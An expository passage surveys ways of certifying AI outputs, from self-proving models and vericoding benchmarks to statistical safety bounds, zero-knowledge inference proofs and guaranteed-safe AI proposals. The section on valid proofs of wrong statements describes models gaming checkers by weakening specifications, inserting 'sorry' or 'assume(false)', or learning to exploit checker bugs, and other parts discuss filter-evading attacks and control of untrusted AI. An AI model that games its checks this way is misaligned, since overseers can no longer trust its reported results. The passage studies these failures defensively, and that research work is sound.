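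Amit and colleagues separate two guarantees. The first concerns the verifier $V$, a checker that somebody has written by hand. For every input $x$, every wrong answer $y$ and every prover $P$, including one that knows $V$'s code and has unlimited computing power,

$$\Pr[V \text{ accepts } y \text{ after interacting with } P] \le s.$$

The number $s$ is the *soundness error*, which is zero for the greatest common divisor. The second guarantee concerns the model and holds only on average. For inputs drawn from a distribution $\mu$, $V$ accepts the model's answer and proof with probability at least $\beta$, so the model answers correctly with probability at least $\beta - s$.

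Ordinary accuracy figures may no longer apply when the inputs in service differ from the test inputs. Self-proving models avoid this problem. The verifier may reject more of their answers on unfamiliar inputs, but the answers it accepts are as reliable as before.

The word "interacting" means that a verifier may ask questions. Suppose a colour-blind man doubts that two otherwise identical balls have different colours. Behind his back he either swaps them or doesn't, then shows them to the prover and asks whether he swapped them. A prover who saw no difference could only guess, and would guess right 20 times in a row about once in a million attempts. In theory, a verifier can use such exchanges to check the answer to any yes-or-no problem that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, although the prover may need an enormous amount of time.

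Amit and colleagues trained small transformers with 6.3 million parameters on pairs of numbers up to 10,000. In *transcript learning*, the model learns to imitate answers followed by proofs that the verifier accepts. In *reinforcement learning from verifier feedback*, the model makes its own attempts, and training makes the accepted ones more likely. This works only if the verifier already accepts some of the model's attempts. A third method adds the first few steps of Euclid's algorithm to the proofs that the model imitates.

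| Training | Correct answers | Accepted proofs |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | – |
| Transcript learning | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| Transcript learning, then reinforcement learning | 98.9% | 78.3% |
| Transcript learning with intermediate steps | 98.6% | 96.0% |

With plain transcript learning, the model gave a correct answer without a valid proof for 38.5% of the pairs. A strict consumer has to throw those answers away. Intermediate steps reduced this share to 2.6%, and the runs to test them took about 75 minutes each. The reinforcement learning run took more than a month. (Elsewhere in the paper, the gain from reinforcement learning is slightly different, from 40% to 79.3%.)

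Euclid's algorithm finds both the greatest common divisor and the witness almost instantly, so no network is needed for this task. The experiment shows that a network can learn to supply witnesses, but each of these models handles only one task and depends on a verifier written for it. Training against a checker has since become common for large language models, and Amit and colleagues regard this as an implementation of their method.

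### One function from specification to proof

A much more general verifier already exists for programs. If a language model writes a program together with a proof, the user can check the proof and then run the program without trusting the model. This is the closest current equivalent to the original proof-carrying code, with the language model as producer. The proof covers every input the program will ever receive, so the user gets more than a checked answer to a single question.

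Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), in *A benchmark for vericoding*, call this *vericoding*, in contrast to "vibe coding" from informal descriptions. A person supplies the formal specification, and the model writes the program and the proof. One of their tasks is to add two binary numbers, stored as lists of digits with the lowest digit first. The value of a list is

$$val([\,]) = 0, \qquad val(b, rest) = b + 2 \cdot val(rest),$$

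so the list 1, 1 has the value 3. If the lists $u$ and $v$ contain only zeros and ones, the specification requires that

1. $add(u, v)$ contains only zeros and ones, and
2. $val(add(u, v)) = val(u) + val(v)$.

Both parts are necessary. A program that always returns the empty list would satisfy the first, and one that adds 3 and 4 by returning a list whose only "digit" is 7 could satisfy the second.

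The method that children learn for adding on paper meets the specification:

```
add(u, v) = addc(u, v, 0)

addc(u, v, c):
    if u and v are both empty, return the list [c]
    t = (first digit of u) + (first digit of v) + c
    return (t mod 2), followed by addc(rest of u, rest of v, t div 2)
```

Here `c` is the carry, a missing digit counts as 0, and `t div 2` is half of `t`, rounded down. For 3 + 1, the program twice writes 0 and carries 1, then writes the carry. The result 0, 0, 1 has the value 4.

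A proof has to deal with the carry, which the specification doesn't mention. The model therefore has to come up with a stronger statement about the inner function:

$$val(addc(u, v, c)) = val(u) + val(v) + c.$$

If both lists are empty, both sides equal $c$. Otherwise, let $a$ and $b$ be the first digits and $u'$ and $v'$ the remaining lists, and assume the statement for these shorter lists. Then

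$$val(addc(u, v, c)) = (t \bmod 2) + 2\,\big(val(u') + val(v') + (t \;\mathrm{div}\; 2)\big) = t + 2\,val(u') + 2\,val(v').$$

Since $t = a + b + c$, the right side is $val(u) + val(v) + c$. The sum $t$ is at most 3, so each digit and each carry is 0 or 1. Setting $c = 0$ gives the specification.

The statement about the carry plays the same role as the loop invariant that Necula and Lee had to write by hand for the packet checksum. How much else the model must write depends on the language. In Dafny and in Verus, a verifier for Rust, the model adds such statements to the program and an automatic solver does the algebra. In Lean, the model has to guide the proof itself. Verus also requires a proof that no number grows too large for its storage, which is easy here.

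### How often the models succeed

Bursuc and colleagues collected 12,504 specifications and tested nine language models on most of them. A model usually had five attempts at a task and received the error messages after each failure.

| Language | Tasks | Solved by the best single model | Solved by at least one model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 2,334 | 67.5% (Claude Opus 4.1) | 82.2% |
| Verus | 2,166 | 30.9% (GPT-5) | 44.3% |
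| Lean | 2,361 | 17.9% (GPT-5) | 26.8% |

The binary addition task is one of 62 tasks about large numbers, the hardest set in Dafny and Verus. At least one model solved 48.4% of that set in Dafny, 4.8% in Verus and 12.9% in Lean.

The low figures for Lean are partly due to how the models were tested. A person writing a Lean proof sees what remains to be proved after every step, while the models got this information only five times per task. Bursuc and colleagues also suspect that the models had mostly seen Lean used for mathematics, not for programs.

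These are 2025 models, and progress has been fast. On an older test with 782 Dafny programs, where the model only has to add the missing annotations, the best result rose from 68% in June 2024 to 89% a little over a year later.

Most tasks in the vericoding benchmark need fewer than 100 lines, but more recent work is moving to larger projects. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) adds a second benchmark, Dalek Bench, in which models complete and repair Lean proofs inside an existing code repository. AI systems also helped write a still larger proof, for the Linux checker Keel. Experts directed that work and would have persisted until it was done, so it doesn't provide a success rate, but it shows that AI-assisted proofs are no longer limited to textbook functions.

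### Mathematics with and without a checker

OpenAI has published AI-written mathematics both with and without machine-checkable proofs. In February 2026, it released an internal model's attempts at ten research problems from the First Proof challenge. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) says correctness is hard to establish without expert review. According to Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim*, OpenAI considered at least five attempts likely correct after hearing from experts. One attempt it had been confident about turned out to be wrong, and several others were still under review.

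In August 2026, OpenAI announced solutions to ten problems that had been open for at least ten years, with Lean proofs for all of them. Quartz (2026) reports that the Lean files contain no "sorry", the word that marks a missing proof in Lean.

A sceptic can run Lean on these files instead of reading the 249-page manuscript, but still has to check that the files don't assume an unproved fact as an axiom. Counting uses of "sorry" would not reveal such an axiom. Someone who knows the field also has to read the definitions to confirm that the formal statement is the problem mathematicians had left open. Lean does not check the manuscript, so an explanation there could be wrong even if the theorem is right. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* says that the company helped to formalise the proofs and takes responsibility for their correctness.

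A reader can therefore check whether a theorem from the August results is true mainly by examining its statement, whereas an expert has to examine every step of the First Proof attempts. This difference holds however good the arguments in either are.

The start-up Axiom pairs each machine-checkable proof with one that people can read. Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026) reports that journals have accepted some of this work. Readability matters to mathematicians who want to learn from a proof, but it doesn't affect machine checking. Lean's leaderboard for AI systems accepts any solution that is correct and passes an automatic comparison test, even if it is unreadable.

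### Valid proofs of the wrong statement

A model that can't prove the required statement may change it. Bursuc and colleagues looked for several such tricks, including replacing the required result with "true" and inserting "sorry" in Lean or "assume(false)" in Verus, a false assumption from which everything follows. Their defence, as in proof-carrying code, is for the consumer to keep the specification, insert only the model's program and proof into it, and reject forbidden commands.

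This doesn't help if the specification was wrong from the start. Bursuc and colleagues inspected five random successes for each combination of language and task source, more than a hundred in all. Roughly 9% had specifications that were too weak, and another 15% had specifications that a language model had mistranslated from another language. So in about a quarter of these successes, the proof was valid but the specification didn't quite match the intended task. The share among all tasks may be lower, because weak specifications are easier to meet and are therefore overrepresented among successes.

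Results on another set of 4,006 Lean tasks support the same conclusion. Bursuc and colleagues report these tasks separately because their specifications are weaker and allow more trivial solutions. GPT-5 solved 38.0% of them, about twice its rate on the other Lean tasks.

A second model can catch some of these mistakes. Bursuc and colleagues had a language model compare each translation with its source, partly to catch requirements that had become trivial. The 15% remained after that check.

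The risk of proving the wrong property is greater when the same model writes the specification, the program and the proof. Suppose a user asks for a function that removes duplicates from a list, and the model takes this to mean deleting every item that occurs more than once. Given the list 1, 1, 2, the function would return 2, but the user wanted 1, 2. If the model bases both the specification and the program on its mistaken interpretation, the proof can be valid without revealing the mistake.

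A single example from the user would reveal it. The user can even test the specification before any program exists, by checking that it allows the list 1, 2 and forbids the list 2. Some of the Lean tasks include such tests for the finished program. Bursuc and colleagues hide these tests from the model so that it can't write a program that merely passes them.

Training can make these problems worse. If a model is rewarded for every accepted proof and also writes the specifications, the easiest way for it to get rewards is to write weak specifications. Training can also reward a model for exploiting bugs in the checker. An attacker would have had to look for the bugs in the first Linux checker, but a model that trains on millions of attempts may find such a bug by accident and then learn to use it. A proof that the checker is sound, like the one for Keel, is therefore just as valuable when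 nobody intends harm.

### Answers without a cheap check

Whether an answer has a certificate that is quick to check depends on the exact claim. A route planner can prove that its route between two towns is the shortest. In the method McConnell and colleagues describe, the witness lists the distance from the start to every junction. The checker confirms that no single road would make any of these distances shorter, and that each distance, except the zero at the start, equals a neighbouring junction's distance plus the length of the road between them. For the shortest round trip through 50 towns, the length of a proposed trip is just as easy to check, but no known method always gives a short proof that no shorter trip exists. The consumer may have to accept a weaker claim, such as that the trip is at most 500 kilometres long.

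Image recognition outputs are harder to certify. A network that reports a pedestrian could mark the place in the picture, but a checker would then have to recognise a pedestrian there, which is the original task on a smaller picture. The network has nothing to mark when its answer is "no pedestrian". The run-time monitor in the car avoided this difficulty because its rule used a measured distance and speed.

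People may not agree on what counts as correct advice. If someone asks whether to accept a job in another city, the result may take years to become clear, and the person will never learn how the alternative would have gone. Parts of the advice can still carry certificates. A program can recompute the difference in rent or confirm that a quoted sentence appears in the contract, but it can't confirm that these facts justify the recommendation.

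The verifier can also be trained. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) points out that self-proving models and several related methods rely on hand-crafted verifiers, and studies learned ones instead. A learned verifier can judge answers for which nobody can write a checking rule. But proving soundness would then mean proving how a neural network responds to every possible input, including inputs that a dishonest prover designs to fool it. The consumer had hoped to avoid that kind of proof by checking individual answers.

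## Statistical, interpretability-based and cryptographic certificates

For a pedestrian detector or a chatbot, a consumer usually can't get a proof that covers every input or a quick way to check every answer. The producer can still supply evidence for a weaker claim, such as how often the component fails or which network produced an output. Researchers also call this evidence a certificate, so the consumer has to check which claim each certificate supports.

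### Three thousand trials

Suppose a component fails on a fraction $p$ of inputs, and someone tests it on $n$ inputs drawn independently from the same source. The chance of seeing no failure is $(1-p)^n$. With $p = 0.001$ and $n = 3{,}000$ this is

$$0.999^{3000} \approx 0.0497.$$

A component that fails once in a thousand inputs, or more often, would therefore pass the whole test less than 5% of the time. Setting the chance to exactly 5% and solving for $p$ gives the general bound

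$$p \le 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

If some trials fail, the Clopper–Pearson method (1934) gives the corresponding upper bound on the failure rate. One failure in 3,000 trials raises the bound from 0.1% to about 0.16%.

A certified bound on the failure rate can stop holding when the mix of inputs changes. Suppose a detector never fails by day but misses 2% of pedestrians at night, and 1% of the test images show night scenes. Its failure rate on the test images is 0.02%, well below the certified limit of 0.1%. If half of the images in winter show night scenes, the rate rises to 1%, ten times the limit, even though the detector has not changed. The certificate remains valid only for the original mix.

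The consumer also has to control the sampling. A Farkas certificate is equally good whoever found the multipliers, but the consumer can't tell from a record of 3,000 passed tests whether they were drawn at random, even by rerunning them all. A producer could have run 6,000 tests and deleted the failures. Testing several versions and submitting one that passes can also make the result unreliable, even if no records are deleted. If a producer tests 20 versions that each fail on 0.1% of inputs, the chance that at least one passes all 3,000 trials is about 64%. It is safer for the producer to hand over or irrevocably fix the weights first, and for the consumer to draw the inputs afterwards and count every attempt.

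### Failure rates for language models

*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) uses this arithmetic to bound the probability that a model gives a harmful reply to one fixed prompt. The reply varies because the model picks each token (a word or part of a word) at random, according to probabilities it computes. A setting called temperature controls how often it picks unlikely tokens. In one example, Nazeri and colleagues saw no harmful replies at a temperature of 0.7 and four at 1.0, so a bound for one temperature is weak evidence about the other.

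They also compute lower bounds on the probability of a harmful reply, with no sampling error. If a harmful reply consists of three tokens with probabilities 0.1, 0.02 and 0.5, the model gives that reply with probability 0.001. Adding up the probabilities of different harmful replies gives a lower bound on the total probability of harm. The search for these replies uses heuristics without guarantees, but the bound stays valid because missing some replies only makes the total smaller. The bound can certify that a model is dangerous but not that it is safe, since a total of zero may just mean that the search failed.

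In both cases the consumer has to trust whatever labels a reply as harmful. Nazeri and colleagues allow this labelling to be done by a list of banned words, a trained classifier or human moderators. If a classifier is used, the certificate doesn't cover any kind of harm that the classifier misses.

Users send many different prompts, so other researchers certify behaviour over a stated distribution of prompts. In *Lumos*, Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues (2025) describe a programming language for defining such distributions. A program that generates conversations might follow random paths through a graph linking related harmful questions. Because the distribution is a program, anyone can read it and draw new samples from it. With 95% confidence, they found that the 4-billion-parameter model Qwen-3 has at least a 24% chance of revealing private email information under their adversarial prompts.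 Qwen-VL, which also reads images, gave safe driving responses at most 10% of the time in scenes with a right turn in the rain.

*BEAVER* (2025) combines exact and statistical steps. It computes deterministic bounds for each prompt, and the only sampling is in the choice of prompts, 300 per task. An adversarial context counts as risky if the model outputs an address from a leaked collection of Enron emails with a probability above 10%. For each of five models, at least 42% of the adversarial contexts were risky, with 95% confidence.

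Such results can easily stop applying. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026) bounds how often one language model misjudges the output of another. The bound assumes no change in the distribution of user prompts or in the judged model's weights, decoding procedure or system prompt (its standing instructions). A provider that edits the system prompt may need a new certificate.

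A bound on missed attacks has a similar weakness. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) sensibly uses separate examples to write a filter's instructions and to certify the filter. The bound still assumes that the certification examples are independent samples of future attacks. Attackers who know the filter have a strong incentive to invent attacks unlike those samples.

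Safety bounds weaken as conversations get longer, even without distribution shift. If a model is safe with probability at least 0.99 at every turn, whatever happened in earlier turns, the probability that all 50 turns of a conversation are safe is at least $0.99^{50}$, or about 61%. *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (2026) tries to slow this decline by making additional assumptions about regularities in how conversations develop.

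### Randomised smoothing

Sampling can also support a claim about every input in a region. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, build a new classifier $g$ from any image classifier $f$. Given an image $x$, $g$ returns the label that $f$ is most likely to give to a copy of $x$ with random noise added to every pixel.

Let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation of the noise, and suppose $f$ returns the winning label with probability at least $p_A > 1/2$. Then $g$ returns the same label for every image within a straight-line distance

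$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$$

of $x$. Here $\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$ is the number of standard deviations below which a normally distributed quantity falls with probability $p_A$. For $p_A = 0.9$ this number is 1.28, so noise with $\sigma = 0.5$ gives a radius of 0.64.

The noisy copies form a cloud around $x$, and an attacker who changes the image moves the whole cloud. A classifier loses the winning label fastest if its boundary is flat and perpendicular to the direction of movement. If 90% of the cloud lies on the winning label's side of that boundary, the boundary is 1.28 standard deviations from the centre. Until the centre reaches the boundary, more than half of the cloud is on the winning label's side. The theorem uses no other facts about $f$, so it applies to networks of any size.

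Nobody can compute $p_A$ exactly for a large network. Cohen and colleagues estimate it from 100,000 noisy copies and accept a 0.1% chance of issuing a false certificate. This took 110 seconds per photograph from ImageNet, a large collection with 1,000 categories. They could certify these shares of the photographs with the correct label:

| Radius | Certified and correct | Correct without an attack |
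|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 57% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 57% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 44% |

A radius of 1.0 lets an attacker change one colour value from its minimum to its maximum, or 1,000 values by 8 steps out of 255 each.

A change of season can't invalidate the certificate for a given image, because the certifier generates the noise. The consumer can also draw fresh noise and repeat the estimate. The remaining 0.1% chance of error is a risk mainly if an attacker can request thousands of certificates and wait for a false one. *LipNeXt* (2026) calls even that risk too high for security-critical uses, and criticises the need for thousands of network runs per image.

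The certificate applies to $g$, so a consumer who installs $f$ instead to save time has no guarantee. Like other local robustness certificates, it doesn't show that the label is correct.

Newer versions first pass the noisy image through a denoising network, which lets them use an existing classifier. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) reports better certified accuracy with this approach. Text is harder because one can't add a small amount of Gaussian noise to a word. *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) removes random parts of the input instead.

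### Shorter proofs through understanding

A proof can establish average accuracy without any sampling error. When there are finitely many inputs, one can prove it by running the network on all of them and recording the results, but this proof is usually far too long. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tried to shorten it by using knowledge of how the network works, drawn from *mechanistic interpretability*, the study of the algorithms that trained weights carry out.

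The experiment used 151 small transformers, each trained to read four whole numbers between 0 and 63 and return the largest. Each transformer has a single layer, which assigns the four numbers *attention weights* that add up to 1 and combines information about the numbers in those proportions. There are $64^4$, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs.

The trained networks give more attention to larger numbers and copy what they attend to. On average, each increase of 1 in a number multiplies its attention by about 3.4. For the input 62, 63, 62, 62, the attention ratios are therefore roughly 1 : 3.4 : 1 : 1, and 63 gets 53% of the attention, slightly more than the three 62s combined.

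The first shortcut uses the way attention mixes its inputs. Take the input 12, 40, 7, 30. Suppose the network answers correctly on all inputs that end in 30 and contain only 40, 30 and 12, and on all that end in 30 and contain only 40, 30 and 7. Then it must also answer correctly on the original input. The proof therefore only has to cover inputs with at most three different numbers, and further shortcuts make each of these quick to check.

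The shortest proofs avoid checking every combination of three numbers by replacing the table of attention scores with a much simpler one, in which the score depends on the size of the number being read. They then assume the worst-case error from everything this simplification leaves out.

| Proof | Accuracy it guarantees | Arithmetic operations |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 99.92% | $2^{47}$ |
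| At most three different numbers | 95.31% | $2^{25}$ |
| No loop over three numbers | 70.2% | $2^{21}$ |
| Same, with a cruder sum of worst cases | 34.9% | $2^{21}$ |

These figures are averages over the 151 networks. The second proof takes about four million times fewer operations than the first, and the accuracy it guarantees is less than five percentage points lower. The third is 16 times shorter than the second but guarantees only 70% accuracy. The networks' actual accuracy is unchanged, but the guarantee is lower because the proof can't rule out errors from the parts of the networks that nobody has explained.

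The certificate consists of a theorem that a certain calculation never overstates the accuracy of any network of this design, and the result of that calculation for the network's particular weights. The consumer can repeat the calculation. Gross and colleagues give the theorems and proofs in their appendices, but a consumer who wants to check everything by machine would also need formal versions of them.

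The guarantee is for average accuracy when all inputs are equally likely. An accuracy of 95.31% allows errors on about 787,000 of the 16.8 million inputs, and the proof doesn't identify them. Even with the exhaustive proof, the average network gives about 13,000 wrong answers, and an attacker could use any of them.

The main obstacle to applying this approach to larger models is the part of the model's behavior that the interpretation leaves unexplained. When Gross and colleagues separately simplified each of the matrices behind the attention scores, the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the bound useless. They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why small errors don't add up in practice.

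### Later attempts on larger models

*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) used compact proofs to test an explanation of networks that had learned a kind of abstract multiplication. The proofs gave useful bounds for a large fraction of the networks. Many of the others did not work as the explanation described, so a failed proof can show that an explanation is wrong.

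People still had to write the proof by hand for each type of network. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) outlines how to derive one automatically from a *crosscoder*, a second network that represents the activity in several layers as a combination of a few features. For small language models that write children's stories, this gave meaningful bounds for single layers, but the errors for a whole model were too large to guarantee anything.

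Another project checks the explanation of a model instead of its accuracy. Researchers often replace part of a language model with a simpler network whose units have readable labels, then use those labels as the explanation. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, show how this can mislead an auditor. For one request about growing a pathogen, the labels on the most active units changed from pathogens to workplace culture when one word was replaced with a synonym.

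Ladner and Althoff used neural network verifiers to bound the difference between a layer and its replacement for all mixtures of such synonyms. Training the replacement with the verifier in mind reduced the bound by about 90% in one layer of GPT-2, a language model from 2019. Even so, they could prove for only two or three of the 20 most active features that the feature stays in the top 20. The model may be partly responsible, since swapping in a single synonym changed its predicted next token in 21% of cases. The verifiers also can't follow the synonyms through the whole model, so the proof for each layer covers only a region built around activity that the researchers recorded there.

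### BlockCert and its recorded prompts

*BlockCert* (Andric, 2025) is explicitly modeled on proof-carrying code. A transformer is a stack of *blocks*, each of which updates a list of numbers kept for each token. BlockCert copies each block into a simple explicit format, runs the original and the copy on recorded prompts, and issues a certificate that records the differences. The certificate also contains hashes of the files, so a recipient can detect later changes. A small program reruns the comparison and checks that the differences and hashes match those in the certificate.

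The certificate guarantees less than its name implies. In these experiments, the copy has the same weights as the original, so the comparison mostly measures numerical differences between two programs that do the same calculation. The test on GPT-2 used two prompts. For TinyLlama, which has 1.1 billion parameters, Andric used four short prompts totaling 90 tokens, then ten harder ones totaling 251. A block typically passes if the copy is within 0.01 of the original on 94% of the tokens and also passes a second test of its effect on predictions. The differences on the remaining tokens may be larger.

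The certificate's claim is therefore that the two programs agreed to this extent on these prompts, and that rerunning them gives the same figures. Andric calls the certificates "replayable, hash-tied empirical summaries". The consumer must trust the comparison program and whoever chose the prompts and thresholds.

BlockCert also has a real theorem, which Andric proved in Lean. If the copy of block $i$ differs from the original by at most $\varepsilon_i$ on every input, and block $j$ can stretch a distance by a factor of at most $L_j$, then the outputs of the two complete models differ by at most

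$$\sum_i \varepsilon_i \prod_{j>i} L_j.$$

The recorded prompts can't establish that the condition holds on every input. The stretching factors are also a problem, because Andric's upper bounds for five of TinyLlama's 22 blocks lie between 160,000 and 600,000. If the bounds for the other blocks are no smaller, the formula multiplies the first block's error by at least $10^{109}$, whereas the largest difference he measured was about 2.13.

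A valid certificate of this kind may guarantee little, as an experiment on refusals shows. Andric weakened one part of TinyLlama and recorded the effect on 12 harmless and 12 harmful requests. The edited model still answered the harmless requests and refused three of the harmful ones, up from none before the edit. A certificate can record these results correctly even though the model fails to refuse the other nine harmful requests.

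### Proofs of which model ran

A customer who pays for answers from a large model can't normally tell whether the provider has substituted a cheaper one, because providers usually don't want to reveal their weights and the customer couldn't run the model anyway. A cryptographic certificate can let the customer check for a substitution without seeing the weights or running the model.

The provider first publishes a *commitment* $c$, a short string that fixes the weights without revealing them. With each answer $y$ to a prompt $x$, it then proves the statement

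$$\exists W:\; \mathrm{commit}(W) = c \;\land\; f_W(x) = y.$$

The proof shows that the provider knows weights that match the commitment, and that running the model with them on this prompt gives this answer. The proof is *zero-knowledge* if it reveals nothing else about the weights.

Random tests can catch a wrong result with less computation than repeating the calculation. Suppose someone claims that multiplying two tables of numbers $A$ and $B$, each with 1,000 rows and columns, gives $C$. Repeating the multiplication in the usual way takes a billion individual multiplications. The checker can instead pick a random list of numbers $r$ and compare $A(Br)$ with $Cr$, which takes three million. If $C$ is wrong, the two results agree only for a few choices of $r$. Practical systems extend this idea to whole networks and combine it with commitments, so the customer never sees $A$ or $B$.

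The customer has to trust the checking program, the description of the model's arithmetic and the cryptographic assumptions behind the commitment. The commitment must also belong to the right model. In *NanoZK* (2026), the checker compares it with the announced model identity. The formula contains no requirement on $y$, so the provider can produce a valid proof that the committed weights generated a reply even if the reply gives working instructions for a poison or the model has a hidden backdoor.

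Producing these proofs is still slow. *DiFR* (2025) cites one system that needed about 2,646 seconds per token for a model with 7 billion parameters. Another, zkLLM, took 803 seconds per run of a 13-billion-parameter model, after 986 seconds to compute the commitment. If each token requires one such run, proving a long answer of 2,000 tokens would take more than 18 days.

A transformer can process all the tokens of a finished text in one run, so a provider can generate the answer first and prove it afterwards. This presumably explains why *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) gives only 0.02 to 0.9 seconds per token for published systems. For the two systems with a reported time without a proof, running the model with a proof takes about 10 to 1,000 times as long. Checking a proof takes milliseconds to seconds. For zkLLM on a 7-billion-parameter model, *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight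 Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured 388 seconds to produce a 183-kilobyte proof and 2.4 seconds to check it.

More recent systems have lowered the cost further. *Sable* (2026) proves the exact bits of a language model's output, so there is no rounding difference between the proved calculation and the real one. A proof takes 41 to 50 times as long as the calculation it covers. Proving a text of about 4,000 tokens costs 6.4 cents if the graphics processor rents for $2.50 an hour. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) covers complete replies from Qwen3 with 0.6 billion parameters, a much smaller model than zkLLM's, and its current prover needs 100 gigabytes of main memory. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) still classes such systems as early-stage infrastructure.

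A customer may not need a proof for every answer if the provider has to commit to each answer before learning which ones it must prove. If the provider used a cheaper model for 1% of the answers, requesting proofs for 300 randomly chosen answers would expose the substitution with a probability of about 95%, by the same arithmetic as for the 3,000 trials.

Commitments can also fix one weakness of statistical certificates. A customer who has tested a model on 3,000 random prompts can confirm that the tested weights are still in use by requiring proofs against the same commitment. But the proofs can't show that users still send the same kinds of prompts.

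## Certificates for large general-purpose AI models

The networks with machine-checkable proof trees have well under a million parameters, while large language models have billions. Yet some of the boldest claims for proof-carrying code are about these larger models and their successors. *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) argues that proof is the only path to controllable artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people.

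One argument for certifying the work of large AI models is that even a highly intelligent system can't prove a false theorem in a sound proof system. The checker can also be small, and one for the proof language Metamath takes only 300 lines of Python. People could therefore accept work from an AI they don't trust at all if it came with a proof that passed the checker, as a kernel accepts a stranger's packet filter.

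Tegmark and Omohundro don't expect anyone to prove much about a language model's weights, because they consider its inner workings far too messy. In their proposal, neural networks would do the learning, and AI tools would then convert what the networks learned into ordinary code with a proof attached. They expect this conversion to lose little, because they think networks are successful because they are easy to train, and a trained network is just one way of running a calculation. In a toy example from Tegmark's talk *Provably Safe AI*, a program extracted Python code from a network that had learned to add numbers, and the researchers proved in Dafny that the code adds all numbers correctly, including those outside the training set.

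Extracting everything a language model knows is a far larger job. Tegmark and Omohundro admit that an AI may need AGI-level intelligence to put its own knowledge into code, in which case this route would open only after someone had built the thing it was meant to control. (They hope that a second AI, studying the first one's weights, could do it sooner.)

Their plan also covers AI that remains a black box. Such a system would have to supply a safety proof for each action it recommends, and tamper-resistant hardware would not carry out the action without one. Graphics processors would run only certified programs, and DNA synthesisers and drones would work the same way.

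The claim that this is the only path rests on Gödel's completeness theorem, which says that a statement has a proof if it holds in every situation that fits the axioms. Since computers have finitely many states, Tegmark and Omohundro conclude that a safety property without a proof can be violated, and that a powerful adversary may find the violation. This is right for a completely described machine, because checking every state would itself be a proof. But as with large networks, that proof may be too long for anyone to find. And if the axioms describe the machine's surroundings only partly, the violation may occur in a situation that the axioms allow but that never arises in practice.

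### A world model, a specification and a verifier

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, put the plan in a more general form. The 17 authors include Tegmark and Omohundro, and also Seshia and Barrett, whose work on specifications and network verifiers came up earlier. A *guaranteed safe* system in their sense has three parts besides the AI:

- a *world model*, which describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect the world,
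- a *safety specification*, which defines the acceptable effects, and
- a *verifier*, which produces a certificate that the system meets the specification relative to the world model.

In simplified form, the certificate establishes

$$\forall M \in \mathcal{M}:\; \Pr_M[\text{the system violates the specification}] \le \delta,$$

where $\mathcal{M}$ is the set of world models that the consumer can't rule out and $\delta$ is the risk that society accepts. If $\delta$ is zero, this is an ordinary safety proof.

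This formula need not include the weights. Suppose an AI proposes a plan for tomorrow's work at a chemical plant. The world model gives the temperatures and pressures that could result, the verifier tries to prove that they stay within limits, and the plant carries out the plan only if the proof succeeds. The AI could also design a *policy*, a rule that picks an action in every situation, which the verifier would certify once. In both cases, the AI itself can remain opaque. Dalrymple and colleagues expect this approach to often be easier than explaining the AI. They compare it to chess, where the rules are much simpler than any policy that plays well.

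Network properties stop at the output. The world model is there because the consumer wants to restrict what happens afterwards.

Dalrymple and colleagues grade each part by how much safety it would provide if it worked:

| Part | Level 0 | An intermediate level | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | None; the assumptions are implicit in the training data | 3: models of cause and effect that human experts have fully audited | 5: none needed, because the specification covers all possible worlds |
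| Safety specification | None | 4: a logical formula in which neural networks define some of the concepts | 7: everything that people might want, in all contexts |
| Verifier | No quantitative guarantee | 6: sampling that would cover every input if it ran forever | 10: a sound bound on the risk, with a proof short enough for people to read |

The stop-sign network that Xie and colleagues used as a definition would be at level 4 of the middle row. Testing, including automated searches for bad outputs, covers levels 1 to 5 of the verifier scale, and Dalrymple and colleagues want at least level 8 for a strong guarantee. The scales are useful because a proposal can be near the top of one and near the bottom of another. For example, a flawless proof about a simulator that nobody understands has a verifier at level 9 and a world model at level 1.

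### Proofs are about models

Critics accept the logic of the proofs but object to what they would be about. Before the Perseverance rover landed on Mars in 2021, engineers used formal verification to look for design errors in one of its landing computers. Their result covered the computer's logic but not the parachute, the wind or a defective transistor, and nobody had a proof that the rover would land safely. No drone or DNA synthesiser today comes with a proof that it is harmless, although such a proof would be worth a lot of money.

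*On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes an earlier version of this objection from the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who suspected that a safety proof might become irrelevant when physicists next revise their theories. This seems the least serious of the problems. Dalrymple and colleagues answer that current theories are accurate for everything an AI system is likely to encounter, and that a specification can require the system to stay within those conditions. The errors that matter are more likely to come from the approximations engineers use to derive the behavior of bridges and engines from that of atoms.

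The general reply is that every way of making AI safe depends on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit, so a regulator can dispute them. This is a good reason to prefer explicit models, but it doesn't make any particular model accurate.

Dalrymple and colleagues also propose to include the model's possible errors in the guarantee. If a proof covers $n$ steps and the model is wrong with probability at most $\varepsilon$ at each step, the specification holds in the real world with probability at least

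$$(1 - \varepsilon)^n.$$

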